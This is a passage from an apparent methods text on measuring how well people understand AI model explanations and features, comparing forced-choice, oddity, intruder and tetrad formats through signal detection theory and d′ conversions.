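Both control scores were significantly above 50%, with 95% confidence intervals of 58.1% to 62.0% for ResNet-50 and 51.3% to 55.9% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues explain that if, for example, all the least activating examples show corn and one of the new photographs also shows corn, people could infer that the answer must be the other photograph. They conclude that raw scores from different models aren't comparable, and point out that subtracting the control scores puts ViT-B/32 ahead of ResNet-50.

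The first conclusion is sound, but the reversal is too small to show that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand. The two gains in d′ differ by only 0.07. Sampling error in the control scores alone gives that difference a standard error of about 0.05, and the original scores of 83% and 80% also have errors. Rounding those scores to whole percentages could shift the difference by up to 0.05.

Subtraction also assumes that what people learn from the two sets of examples is additive. If the two sets provide independent evidence and people combine it as well as possible, the squares of the d′ values add instead. The strongly activating examples would then contribute a d′ of 1.30 for ResNet-50 and 1.18 for ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 would again rank higher. The control shows that a three-point lead in the raw scores is not good evidence that one model is easier to understand, but it doesn't establish which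 model is easier.

It also doesn't show where the extra correct answers came from. Participants may have used exclusion, or the strongly activating photographs may have stood out even without examples. Trials that showed only the two new photographs would distinguish these possibilities. Borowski and colleagues ran such trials and found scores close to 50%, but they tested a different model.

### Whether knowing what a feature is not counts

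A defender of the original task could reply that someone who knows a unit does not respond to corn knows something true about it. The working definition of understanding even seems to require such knowledge, since under it people must be able to distinguish what the model does from what it does not do. Borowski and colleagues also presented the least activating images as part of the explanation. On this view, the 60% score partly measures what people learned from the explanation, and the right baseline is a group that sees no examples.

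The reply is fair if the researchers want to know how useful the whole display is for this task, but weaker if they want to know whether people understand what the unit does. Knowing only that the answer is not corn lets a participant choose between corn and something else, but is little help in choosing between a street scene and a bowl of fruit. The task makes this knowledge look more useful than it is because the wrong answer always comes from the same extreme as the least activating examples.

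Images at that extreme may also have little distinct effect on the model's output. Borowski and colleagues measured each unit's activity before a step in the network that turns all negative values into zero. After that step, a photograph that produces a very negative value has the same effect as one that produces a slightly negative value. A participant who learns to recognise the very negative photographs has therefore learned a distinction that is not passed on to the rest of the network.

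Researchers can keep the two-way choice but show only strongly activating examples, as Borowski and colleagues did in some conditions. They can also use wrong answers that resemble the right ones, such as a bird without visible feathers for a unit that responds to feathers. This makes it harder to find the right answer by exclusion or general likeness.

### Clicking on the feature

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with the localizability task. People see a single new photograph, with no second one to rule out, and click on the part where they expect the feature to be active.

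A heat map of the feature's activity provides the right answer. Colin and colleagues first find the click's percentile, p, which is the share of the photograph's pixels with no more activity than the clicked spot. They also find the percentile of the average activity, p<sub>μ</sub>. The score runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the clicked spot has exactly average activity:

- If p is below p<sub>μ</sub>, the score is 0.5 × p ÷ p<sub>μ</sub>.
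- Otherwise, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p<sub>μ</sub>) ÷ (1 − p<sub>μ</sub>).

Suppose a feature is active in one small area, so that 80% of the pixels have below-average activity. A click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75, and a click at the 40th percentile scores 0.25. The scoring adjusts raw percentiles because they are hard to compare between features whose activity spreads more or less widely.

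Colin and colleagues call a score of 0.5 chance, but clicking at random doesn't always average 0.5. With the feature just described, random clicks would land on below-average pixels four times out of five and score 0.35 on average. If half of the pixels had below-average activity, random clicks would average 0.5. The average score for random clicking therefore still varies between features and between models. It is lower when features are more concentrated, so this variation can't explain why models with more concentrated features scored higher in the study.

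People who have learned nothing will probably click on the main object, which will beat random clicking if features tend to be active there. Researchers can measure this advantage by giving some participants examples of the wrong feature, much as Colin and colleagues did with the two-way task.

The heat maps only estimate where the feature is active. A single method, RISE, produced both the heat maps that participants studied and the ones used to score their clicks, so participants could do well by learning what RISE tends to highlight. Colin and colleagues checked for this kind of dependence by rescoring the clicks with a different method, and the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

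Removing the second photograph also removes the noise items. Participants are told to click where the feature is most pronounced, not to judge whether it is present. If a feature responds only to dogs' heads, a participant who thinks it responds to any animal's head will still click on the right spot in a photograph of a dog. To catch this mistake, researchers would need to include photographs in which the feature is inactive, such as one of a horse, and let participants answer that it is absent.

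## Picking the odd one out

In an oddity task, participants see several items, all but one of the same kind, and pick the exception without being told what makes it different. Sensory scientists call the three-item version the triangle test. Machine learning researchers usually show five or six items and call the exception the intruder.

In the moderation study, the odd message could be the only flagged one of three or the only unflagged one, so participants couldn't just pick the message that made the strongest impression, as they would in a forced choice.

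### The closest pair

Signal detection theory usually assumes that participants find the two messages whose impressions are most alike and name the third. Suppose d′ is 1, so impressions of unflagged messages centre on 0 and impressions of flagged ones on 1. On one trial, a participant might form these impressions:

| Message | Model's decision | Strength of impression |
|---|---|---|
| "This exam is going to kill me" | Not flagged | −1.2 |
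| "Somebody should burn that stadium down" | Not flagged | 0.4 |
| "You'll regret this, Sam" | Flagged | 1.1 |

The participant correctly picks the message to Sam when asked which one the model flagged. When asked for the odd one out, the same participant compares the gaps between messages. The stadium message and the message to Sam are the closest pair, at 0.7 apart, while the exam and stadium messages are 1.6 apart, so the participant wrongly picks the exam message.

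In general, an oddity judge is right only if the odd message lies far enough from the other two. Its distance from their midpoint must be more than one and a half times the gap between them. Christensen gives a formula for how often this happens, which is equivalent to:

share correct = √2 ∫ {Φ[(d′ − 1.5g) ÷ √1.5] + Φ[(−d′ − 1.5g) ÷ √1.5]} φ(g ÷ √2) dg, with g running from 0 to ∞

Here g is the gap between the two messages of the same kind, and √1.5 is the standard deviation of the odd message's distance from their midpoint. The first Φ is the probability that the odd message lies far enough above the other two, and the second that it lies far enough below them. The probability of a correct pick is 33% when d′ is 0, 42% when it is 1, 60% when it is 2 and 78% when it is 3. A three-way forced choice gives 63% when d′ is 1.

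In the triangle test, the curve is flat at a d′ of 0, so a slight understanding of the explanation barely changes the score. Raising d′ from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 in a three-way forced choice. A slight understanding makes flagged messages seem slightly more threatening. This helps the judge if the odd flagged message already seemed more threatening than the other two, but hurts if it seemed less threatening, because the change brings it closer to them. At a d′ of 0, the two cases are equally common and their effects cancel out. The formula is symmetric too, since changing the sign of d′ only swaps its two terms.

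### Judges who know where the two kinds lie

A participant who knows which quality matters can do better. *Some Memories are Odder than Others*, by O'Connor, Guhl and colleagues, describes the independent-observation rule. The judge ranks the three impressions by strength and decides whether the middle message is flagged. If it seems unflagged, the judge picks the strongest as the odd one out, and if it seems flagged, the judge picks the weakest. In the example, the middle impression is 0.4, below the halfway point of 0.5, so the judge correctly picks the message to Sam. At a d′ of 1, this rule gives about 45% correct instead of 42%.

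According to Versfeld, Dai and Green in *The optimum decision rules for the oddity task*, the best rule depends on how the impressions vary together. The closest-pair rule suits highly correlated impressions. For example, if all three messages come from the same heated argument, they will all seem threatening, and only the differences between them help identify the odd one out.

Someone who has read the explanation "The model flags threats aimed at a person" knows which quality to look for and may switch to a better rule for picking the odd one out. If researchers use the triangle formula to convert scores both for people who have read an explanation and for people who have not, part of the apparent gain in d′ will come from the change of rule.

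With more than three items, the closest-pair rule becomes "name the item farthest from the average of the set". The formula also becomes harder to evaluate, so *A table of d′ for M-alternative odd-man-out forced-choice procedures* (Craven, 1992) gives simulated d′ values for 3 to 32 items. Researchers should check which rule such a table assumes before using it.

Some evidence suggests that people follow the closest-pair rule. Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, had 18 employees of a poultry research institute smell sets of three scented paper strips. At different times, they were asked to pick the odd strip, the strongest or the weakest. If the formulas for oddity and forced choice are both right, they should give the same d′ for the same pair of concentrations. For every tenfold rise in concentration, d′ rose by 3.90 with the oddity formula and by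 3.56 with the forced-choice formula. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows a true difference of about 1.

Frijters also included 108 sets of three identical strips. When asked to pick the odd one out, people chose the first strip 47 times, the middle one only 26 times and the last 35 times. This fits the closest-pair rule, under which the odd item is always the strongest or the weakest. The nose adapts as it smells one strip after another, so the first tends to seem strongest and the last weakest, with the middle one in between. Readers may also get used to threats as they read a set of messages, so researchers should counterbalance the position of the odd item in message tasks too.

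### Matching, comparing and sorting

Three related tests also ask people to judge how alike items are without naming a property.

In the duo-trio test, participants see a reference message and then two more, and pick the one that is of the same kind as the reference. The assumed rule is to pick whichever is closer to the reference. If the reference is unflagged, a participant is right when the flagged message seems more threatening than the other unflagged one and the two together average above the reference. They are also right when both of these are reversed. The two conditions are independent, with probabilities Φ(d′ ÷ √2) and Φ(d′ ÷ √6), so:

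share correct = Φ(d′ ÷ √2) Φ(d′ ÷ √6) + [1 − Φ(d′ ÷ √2)] [1 − Φ(d′ ÷ √6)]

Participants who guess are right 50% of the time, and those with a d′ of 1 are right 58% of the time. Here too, accuracy barely rises as d′ first increases from zero, because a participant whose impressions are reversed can still match the messages correctly.

In the same-different task, participants see two messages and say whether they are of the same kind. They need a criterion for how large a gap counts as different, so response bias again affects their answers. With a d′ of 1, someone who answers "different" whenever the gap is more than 1 will give that answer for 58% of the pairs that differ and 48% of the pairs that don't. With a criterion of 2, those rates fall to 26% and 16%. Researchers therefore need both rates to work out d′. They also need to choose between two decision rules. Dai, Versfeld and Green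 (1996) show in *The optimum decision rules in the same-different paradigm* that the best rule again depends on whether the two impressions are independent or highly correlated. When they are independent, judges do better if they classify each message separately and check whether the two classifications match.

In the tetrad test, participants sort four messages, two flagged and two unflagged, into pairs. If they pair the two messages that seem most threatening and the two that seem least threatening, they are correct whenever both flagged messages seem more threatening than both unflagged ones, or both seem less threatening. Four items can be split into pairs in three ways, so the guessing rate is one third, as in the triangle test. A d′ of 1 gives 49% correct answers.

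### A difference nobody can name

The main reason to use an oddity task is that researchers don't have to tell participants what to look for. O'Connor and colleagues repeat a textbook example about novice wine drinkers, who may not be able to describe how a Burgundy differs from a claret but can still try to say which of three glasses tastes different. Frijters adds that researchers don't need to measure the difference either. An answer is right if the participant chose the item from the odd batch, whatever distinguishes the batches.

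Researchers usually test a feature inside a language model by writing a short description of it and checking whether the description predicts when the feature is active. If the predictions fail, the description may be bad, or the feature may make no sense to people. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, question the assumption that a feature people can understand must have a meaning they can put into words. They count a feature as interpretable if people can intuitively distinguish texts that activate it from texts that don't.

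An oddity task can test whether people understand an explanation, but it tests this more narrowly than the prediction tests described earlier. Participants have to learn the pattern from the same items they judge, so a low score may mean only that four or five examples were too few. A high score doesn't show which pattern participants saw, and that pattern may be only part of what the feature responds to.

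### Intruders in topic models

The intruder task comes from research on topic models, which sort large collections of documents into topics. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities. Researchers had long assumed that these topics were meaningful to people but had rarely tested it. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) took a topic's five most probable words, added a sixth that was improbable in that topic, and asked people which word didn't belong. Most people readily pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the topic's own words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and one in six guesses will be right.

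The sixth word also had to be probable in some other topic, because people might otherwise have rejected it just for being rare. In a second task, people saw an article's title and opening along with four topics. The model had assigned three of those topics to the article, and people had to pick the one that didn't fit.

Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. Eight online workers did each task. The correlated topic model generally predicted the words in new documents best, but people were worst at finding the intruders in its topics. The researchers concluded that models with a better fit to the data may be less meaningful to people.

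The choice of intruders could explain some of this result. As Chang and colleagues point out, the correlated topic model produces topics that resemble one another, so an intruder from one topic may fit fairly well in another. Its intruders may have been harder to find even if its topics made as much sense as the other models' topics. This is the same problem as choosing the noise items, and it affects any comparison in which each model supplies its own intruders.

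### Intruders among a feature's texts

Paulo and Belrose adapted the task to SmolLM2, a small language model, using sparse autoencoders to extract features from four of its layers. On each trial, the judge saw five short passages. Four activated the same feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one. Highlights marked the words on which the feature was active. The intruder had about as many highlighted words as the other passages, but they were random.

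The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 features. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Their accuracy was 78% when the four passages were among those that activated the feature most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

The average is far too high to be luck, so people can recognise what many of these features respond to without a written description. But the judges had designed the task and knew how the intruders were made. They also saw several sets for each feature, so they could learn its pattern, although they mixed the features to limit this. People without this experience might do worse.

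Scores for individual features are much less certain, because most come from only 10 to 20 trials. Paulo and Belrose call a feature uninterpretable if it scores 20% or less, and slightly interpretable if it scores between 20% and 40%. Someone who guesses on every trial has a 32% chance of scoring above 20% by getting at least three out of ten right, so about a third of the features that mean nothing to people would seem slightly interpretable. The cut-off is too low, and doubling the number of trials doesn't fix this, since a guesser has a 37% chance of getting more than four out of 20 right. If the cut-off were five out of ten, a guesser would reach it only about 3% of the time.

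The opposite mistake also happens. If people find a feature's intruder 40% of the time in the long run, they still have a 17% chance of getting two or fewer right in ten trials, which would put the feature in the uninterpretable group.

### Finding the intruder without understanding

Judges can sometimes find the intruder from cues unrelated to the feature. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) checked for this in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of a model that predicts protein structure. The items were stretches of 33 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, with highlights where the feature was active. Four stretches activated the feature, and the intruder came from a protein chosen for a different feature. The judge was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the same checks would work with human judges.

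The most serious danger was that the highlights would give away the intruder. Each real stretch was centred on the point where the feature was most active, so its centre was highlighted. If Jedryszek and Crook had highlighted random positions in the intruder, its centre would usually not have been highlighted, and a simple rule that looked only at the positions of the highlights would have found the intruder 80.4% of the time. They instead copied the intruder's highlights from another stretch that did activate the feature. With these highlights, the rule was right in 20.4% of the 5,640 trials, almost exactly the guessing rate.

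Paulo and Belrose used random highlights, so some of their 65% could come from a similar cue. If a feature tends to be active on several words in a row, scattered highlights would identify the intruder. The size of the effect is unknown, since it depends on where the real highlights usually fell. Anyone with the original trials could measure it by testing how often a rule based only on highlight positions picks the intruder.

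A weaker cue remained in the protein study because the intruder sometimes had a different number of highlights from the other stretches. Picking the stretch with the most unusual number was right 24.2% of the time. Claude was right in 48% of the trials in which the intruder alone had the most unusual number and in 32% of the others. Jedryszek and Crook estimate that the cue added about three percentage points to Claude's overall score of 34.3%.

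In 5.8% of the trials, the supposed intruder activated the feature after all, but removing these contaminated trials only lowered the score from 34.3% to 34.0%. The intruder's position mattered more. Claude found the intruder 28% of the time when it came first and 40% when it came last. Because the order was random, this effect could not favour one feature over another.

The most revealing check used a rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted, a cue that was part of the feature, and ignored their surroundings. The rule scored 36.3%, slightly more than Claude. Claude identified 17 features at least half of the time, and the rule did the same for 16 of them. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the other stretches, Claude was right only 15% of the time, no better than guessing. It had probably learned, for example, that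 a feature responds to histidine, but not that it responds to histidine where the protein binds zinc.

These scores reflect a real property of a feature, its response to one amino acid, but they don't show that the judge understood anything more specific. To test that, Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders whose highlighted amino acids match those in the other stretches, much as the moderation study needs unflagged threats against buildings.

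Researchers should also include some features whose intruders are easy to find. Jedryszek and Crook used 20 features that each respond to a single amino acid. Claude at first scored 17% on them because the length of its answers was limited, and when they raised the limit, the score rose to 97%. Without these easy features, they might have concluded that nothing in the model they were studying was interpretable. In a study of people, a low score on easy sets could reveal confusing instructions.

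### Scores below the guessing rate

Some scores are too far below the guessing rate to be luck, which means the judge sees a pattern that leads away from the right answer.

Chang and colleagues tested a topic that included the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words, so the topic scored at most 12.5%. If all eight had been guessing, seven would have agreed on the same wrong word only about once in 8,000 tries. The workers understood the topic's theme well and noticed that the model had included a word that didn't fit.

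Researchers lose this information if they report only the share of correct answers, because a topic that people find meaningless can get a similar score. Converting the score to d′ doesn't help, because d′ can't be negative in these formats. The software that Christensen describes sets d′ to 0 for any score below the guessing rate. Researchers should also report which wrong items people chose and how often they agreed.

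Paulo and Belrose got a more puzzling result when all five passages activated the feature and differed only in strength. The judge in this version, the language model Llama 3.1 70b, found the odd one 51% of the time when one of the weakest passages was hidden among four of the strongest, but about 13% of the time when a strong passage was hidden among weak ones. If strong and weak passages differed only in their average impression, the two scores should have been equal, because the rule depends on distance, not direction.

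The difference could arise because weak passages vary more than strong ones. Features often respond weakly to many loosely related things. If so, the passage that stands out most in a set of four weak passages and one strong one will usually be a weak one. A judge who picks the passage farthest from the average will then be wrong more often than one who guesses at random.

The table shows what this rule predicts if impressions of weak passages spread twice as widely as impressions of strong ones. Distances are measured in standard deviations of the impressions of strong passages.

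| Set of five passages | Predicted, same average | Predicted, averages one unit apart | Llama's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong among four weak | 8% | 13% | About 13% |
| One weak among four strong | 43% | 48% | 51% |

The match is close, but this explanation is an inference, not a finding by Paulo and Belrose. Nobody has measured the two spreads, and it isn't hard to choose two numbers that match two scores. Llama may instead have used the strong passage, as the clearest example, to identify what the feature was about, and then picked the weak passage that fitted worst.

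Experiments on human memory give another reason for caution. O'Connor and colleagues had people study a list of words and then find the odd word among three, either a new word with two studied ones or a studied word with two new ones. Other memory tests suggest that impressions of studied words vary more than impressions of new ones. Both decision rules described above therefore predict that a studied word among new ones will be easier to find. In four experiments with 95 people, the new word among studied ones was easier to find in five of six comparisons.

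The researchers' explanation is that people judge studied words partly by how familiar they seem, but may also remember details of studying them, which makes it easier to recognise that two words in the set are old. Strong passages could likewise make a feature's meaning clear in a way that weak ones don't. This would help explain why a weak passage was easy to find among four strong ones, but not why the score was below 20% for finding a strong passage among four weak ones.

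Researchers could test the unequal-spread explanation directly by asking people to rate how well single passages fit the feature. The slope of the z-score plot would show whether the spreads differ. Researchers could then compare the oddity scores with a prediction based on the ratings, instead of with a model fitted to the oddity scores themselves.

### When items differ in several ways

All the formulas so far assume that items differ in one quality, such as how threatening they seem, but messages also differ in length, topic and tone. In a forced choice, participants know which quality matters and can try to ignore the others. In an oddity task, they may choose based on a real difference that the researchers didn't intend, such as picking a message about football because the other two are about school.

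Models with several dimensions treat each impression as a point in space instead of on a line. *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models* (Greengard, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes such models for the triangle and duo-trio tests. The bell curve becomes a cloud around the item's average position, and the cloud can be wider in some directions than in others. In the triangle test, the judge still finds the closest pair and names the third item, and in the duo-trio test still picks the item closest to the reference.

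The researcher has to decide what "closest" means. Plain distance counts gaps in every direction equally. Greengard and colleagues instead scale each gap by how much impressions vary in that direction, so a gap counts for less where impressions are noisy.

Extra dimensions lower the score even if they contain no information. The formula Greengard and colleagues derive for the duo-trio test shows by how much. Suppose flagged and unflagged messages are 2 standard deviations apart in how threatening they seem. Participants will be right 75% of the time if nothing else varies, 71% if the messages also vary by the same amount in one irrelevant quality, and about 63% if they vary in nine. Converting 63% to d′ with the one-dimensional formula would give about 1.3 instead of 2, although participants perceive the relevant difference just as well.

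Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the items in a set on everything except the quality they want to test. They can also fit a model with several dimensions, which used to be slow because the triangle formula has no simple solution beyond one dimension. Greengard and colleagues reduced the number of quantities in the formula, then trained a small neural network to approximate it. On 6,000 trials in which one person picked the odd colour out of three, their method gave more accurate estimates than a method based on random simulation and fitted the model in 0.3 seconds instead of 44 minutes.

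Colour suits this approach because researchers know its dimensions and can place every item on them. Researchers have no agreed dimensions for forum messages or for passages that activate a feature. Fitting the model also requires many trials, because the size and shape of the clouds must be estimated as well as the distances between them. Matching the items is more practical for most studies of explanations.

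### Sets with no odd item

Like a forced choice, an intruder task can include sets with no right answer. Researchers who study charts have tried this in a similar test, the visual lineup, where viewers see a chart of real data mixed in with charts of simulated data and pick the one that looks most different. If a viewer picks the real chart out of 20, its pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because a guesser would succeed only one time in 20.

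Long and Kay, in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, reanalysed a lineup experiment by Reda and Szafir with signal detection theory. Across 5,664 trials, 59 people saw four charts at a time and either picked the odd one or answered that they saw no difference. In half of the trials, all four charts came from the same source, so Long and Kay could count any pick as a yes and calculate d′ and c as in a yes-no task.

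One participant picked a chart in 36 of the 48 sets that had an odd one and in 15 of the 48 that did not, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.16 and a response bias (c) of −0.09. Two other participants were about equally sensitive with three of the four colour schemes, but one answered "no difference" far more often, even though both had been told that half of the sets had no odd chart. A standard lineup would have hidden this difference because it forces participants to choose a chart.

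The d′ in this analysis measures how well people notice that a set contains an odd chart, not how different the two kinds of chart look to them, so it isn't comparable with a d′ from the triangle formula. Long and Kay also count a hit when a set contains an odd chart but the viewer picks the wrong one, so someone who senses a difference but can't locate it gets the same credit as someone who finds the odd chart.

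An intruder study of features could use the same design by including some sets of five passages that all activate the feature. If judges often claim to see an intruder in these sets, they are finding differences unrelated to whether the feature is active. Researchers should then give each set that has a real intruder two scores, one for whether judges noticed an intruder and one for whether they picked the right passage.

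## Putting scores from different formats on one scale

Frijters had 18 people smell sets of three paper strips. They picked the odd strip 47% of the time. When he asked the same people for the strongest or the weakest strip instead, using the same odours, they were right 65% of the time. Guessing would have given the right answer a third of the time on either question.

Food scientists had known about such results since the 1950s and found them hard to explain. People who had just failed to find the odd sample could still pick the strongest one more often than chance, even though food scientists assumed they had noticed no difference and could only guess. In 1970 the statistician Norman Gridgeman called this the paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators, also known as Gridgeman's paradox. Frijters published a solution in 1979. According to his *Obituary* (2022) in the journal *Chemical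 Senses*, he showed that the two questions differ in difficulty because people who look for the strongest sample already know in which direction it differs from the others.

### Right about the strongest, wrong about the odd one

Suppose participants with a d′ of 1 see 100 sets of three messages, and the model flagged one message in each set. The flagged message makes the strongest impression in about 63 sets, so participants asked which message the model flagged get about 63 right.

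To find the odd one out, participants also need the flagged message to seem sufficiently more threatening than the other two, which it does in only 37 of the 63 sets. In the other 26, the two strongest messages are the closest pair, so participants wrongly name the weakest. They also answer correctly in about five more sets, where the flagged message happens to seem so much less threatening than the others that it stands out, bringing the total to 42 right answers.

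These participants miss the odd message in 58 sets, but in nearly half of those sets they would have named the flagged message if asked for it. They are Gridgeman's discriminatory nondiscriminators, and asking two questions about the same noisy impressions is enough to produce this result.

### What one sensitivity looks like in each format

Each format has its own psychometric function, a formula that gives the expected share of correct answers for each value of d′. The table shows what these functions predict for the same participant. It includes the specified tetrad, in which participants see four messages and have to pick the two that the model flagged.

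| Format | Guessing | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 | Guessing-corrected score at d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-no, without response bias | 50% | 69% | 84% | 0.38 |
| 2-AFC | 50% | 76% | 92% | 0.52 |
| 3-AFC | 33% | 63% | 87% | 0.45 |
| Duo-trio | 50% | 58% | 75% | 0.16 |
| Triangle | 33% | 42% | 60% | 0.13 |
| Tetrad, sorting into pairs | 33% | 49% | 78% | 0.24 |
| Specified tetrad | 17% | 46% | 77% | 0.36 |

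Sensory scientists often treat a d′ of 1 as the threshold for noticing a difference. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, explain the choice using the 2-AFC test, where a d′ of 1 corresponds to 76% correct, close to the 75% that is halfway between guessing and perfect performance. In a triangle test, the same d′ corresponds to 42% correct, which most readers would take for failure.

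Suppose one study reports that people chose correctly in 70% of two-way choices after reading an explanation, and another reports that people picked the odd one out of three items in 50% of trials. The 70% converts to a d′ of 0.74 and the 50% to a d′ of 1.47, so the second group was about twice as sensitive.

### Correcting for guessing

Many researchers use a simpler correction:

corrected score = (share correct − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate)

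The formula assumes that participants know the answer in a share k of trials and guess blindly in the rest. The share correct is then k + (1 − k) × guessing rate, and solving for k gives the formula. Hosom (2021), in *Worksheets for Sensory Difference Testing*, calls k the proportion of distinguishers.

The last column of the table shows that k differs between formats, whereas it would be the same in every format if people either knew the answer or guessed. A d′ of 1 gives a corrected score of 0.52 in 2-AFC and 0.13 in the triangle test. Applied to Frijters's averages, the correction would mean that his participants noticed the difference in 48% of trials when they looked for the strongest or weakest strip and in 20% when they looked for the odd one. It also puts the two imaginary studies in the wrong order, with 0.40 for the less sensitive group and 0.25 for the more sensitive one.

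*Preference can be more powerful than detection of oddity* (1992) tested the know-or-guess assumption more directly. People got three samples of water, two distilled and one tap. If they either notice a difference or don't, they should identify the odd sample at least as consistently as they prefer the tap water, because those who notice nothing will pick a favourite at random and those who notice a difference may still disagree about which water is nicer. But people chose the tap water as their favourite more consistently than they identified it as the odd one.

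Choosing a favourite works like 3-AFC, since the drinker only has to find the sample with the strongest appeal. Geelhoed, Ennis and MacRae repeated the experiment in *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity* and added two conditions in which the preference question had the same structure as the oddity question, and the advantage of preference disappeared. A model in which everyone had the same d′ and a quarter of people preferred distilled water fitted all the results very well.

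The correction can also mislead in tasks where people set their own criterion for saying yes. In visual memory experiments, Brady found that a widely used score based on the know-or-guess assumption rose by roughly 30% when people's criteria shifted, although their memories had not changed. An explanation that only made people more willing to say yes could also raise such a score.

Know-or-guess is a fair description only when some people work out the rule and others never do, which does happen in explanation studies. In the study by Baer and colleagues, the group with accurate highlighting averaged 69%, which gives a corrected score of 0.38. That is a reasonable estimate of the share of people who worked out the rule, since 45% of the group predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions. But individual scores are better evidence because they show the split without assuming it.

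### The formula has to match the question

Converting a score to d′ requires knowing how participants turned their impressions into answers. Bi and Kuesten inadvertently show this in *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* by using the same rating counts in two examples. The counts give a d′ of 0.92 when they are ratings of single items, but 2.03 when they are ratings of 250 pairs of the same kind and 250 mixed pairs.

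Neither figure is a mistake. Telling mixed pairs from matched ones is much harder than telling one kind of item from the other, because two items of the same kind often seem quite different. A participant with a d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 48% will have a hit rate of about 83% in a yes-no task, but only 58% in a same-different task, where "different" counts as yes. People who separate mixed from matched pairs as well as Bi and Kuesten's numbers imply must be far more sensitive than this participant.

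Researchers studying internal features could ask participants either "Does this passage activate the feature?" or "Do these two passages activate the same feature?", using the same six-point response scale for either question. The recorded data would look alike, but a reader who didn't know which question was asked could misjudge the participants' sensitivity by a factor of two.

Knowing which question people were asked may not be enough to choose the right formula, because people can use different decision rules to answer the same question. In a same-different task, they can classify each item separately or judge the gap between the two, and these rules need different formulas. Wichchukit and O'Mahony recommend using the shape of the ROC curve to find out which rule people followed. The triangle test has the same problem to a lesser degree. People who know what to look for can use a better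 rule, which gives 45% correct at a d′ of 1. The usual triangle formula converts that score to a d′ of about 1.2.

*How task instructions affect performance on the unspecified tetrad test* (2018) describes a way to check whether people sort items into pairs, as the tetrad formula assumes. In the study, 1,857 untrained people received four colour swatches, A to D, that were easy to put in order, with B and C the most alike. Someone who sorts the swatches into two pairs will put A with B and C with D, while someone who only looks for the two most similar swatches will pick B and C. Researchers who study explanations could do the same before the main test, using four messages that range from friendly to menacing.

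Papers sometimes report a d′ calculated with the wrong formula. *Application of Sensory Evaluation to Understand Fresh Apple Cultivar Acceptance in Kazakhstan* reports a d′ of 2.59 for a triangle test in which 27 of 28 people found the odd sample. The triangle formula gives about 5.1. The 2-AFC formula gives 2.55, so a mix-up of that kind seems likely, though the reported figure doesn't match it exactly. Even 5.1 would be unreliable, because one more mistake would have lowered it to 4.4 and a perfect score would have made it infinite.

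### Whether d′ really stays the same

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Estimating Thurstonian Discriminal Distances* (2020) gives procedures for these conversions. According to the standard, in theory the distance "does not depend on the method." The procedures cover only tests in which the items differ in one quality and have equally wide curves, and each person answers once. Most studies of explanations violate at least the last condition.

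Scores may also disagree in practice because the format may change people's impressions, and the formulas account only for how people use those impressions. In a taste test, saliva dilutes the taste, the tongue adapts to it, and the memory of the first sample has faded by the time the taster reaches the third, all of which adds noise. Since d′ measures distance in units of noise, a format that adds noise lowers d′, and no conversion can restore it.

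Several experiments have nevertheless found good agreement. Frijters's oddity and forced-choice results differed by about 9% after he converted them, though the agreement is clear only across his whole range of concentrations. At one concentration, two groups of nine people had a d′ of 1.16 and 1.05 in the triangle test, while the two forced-choice questions gave 0.86 and 0.56. Each of these values is based on 54 answers, so a study with this much data that compared formats at a single level of difficulty could have found anything from close agreement to a large difference.

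*Corroborating the 2-AFC and 2-AC Thurstonian models* (2004) reports a test with salt solutions in which the average d′ was 1.66 in an ordinary two-way choice and 1.54 when people could also answer "no difference". In *The observed variance of dʹ estimates* (2022), Hautus, van Hout and colleagues had seven judges taste water with orange essence in the triangle test, the tetrad test and a two-way choice with a reference sample as a reminder. The average d′ did not differ significantly between the three tests, but with seven judges this rules out only a large discrepancy and probably not a modest one.

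The extra noise shows in the tetrad test, which needs four samples where the triangle test needs three. Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul (2012), in *A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children*, measured a smaller d′ with four samples. They had expected that fatigue, adaptation and the strain on memory might cause this. With beers that differed only slightly, adult tasters' d′ was 15% lower in the tetrad test than in the triangle test. The tetrad test gives more correct answers at the same sensitivity, so it can keep an advantage even if d′ falls somewhat. For a participant with a d′ of 1 in the triangle test, the two scores would be equal if d′ fell to about 0.7 in the tetrad test. The children's loss was small enough that the tetrad test kept its advantage.

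Adding samples does not always lower d′. In a large comparison, *Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test* (Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul, 2013) found that d′ was significantly higher with the specified tetrad, which uses four samples, than with 2-AFC, which uses two. Ennis, who also co-wrote the study of children, and Jesionka had earlier argued against using the specified tetrad because its theoretical advantage was slight and two more samples would add noise. The 2013 results even suggest that one specified tetrad is more likely to detect a difference than two rounds of 2-AFC, which also take four samples, but the researchers want further tests before anyone relies on this. Perhaps a second example of each kind reminded people what they were looking for, and this helped more than the added noise hurt.

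The rest of the session can also affect d′. In *Variation of d′ estimates in two versions of the A-Not A task*, a small group of tasters had a smaller d′ when one test covered several products than when each product had its own test, even though the format was the same.

So d′ is much more stable across formats than percentages are. The experiments suggest that the formats alone can make d′ differ by 10% or 15%. Guessing-corrected scores differ far more. At a d′ of 1, the score is four times as high in 2-AFC as in the triangle test.

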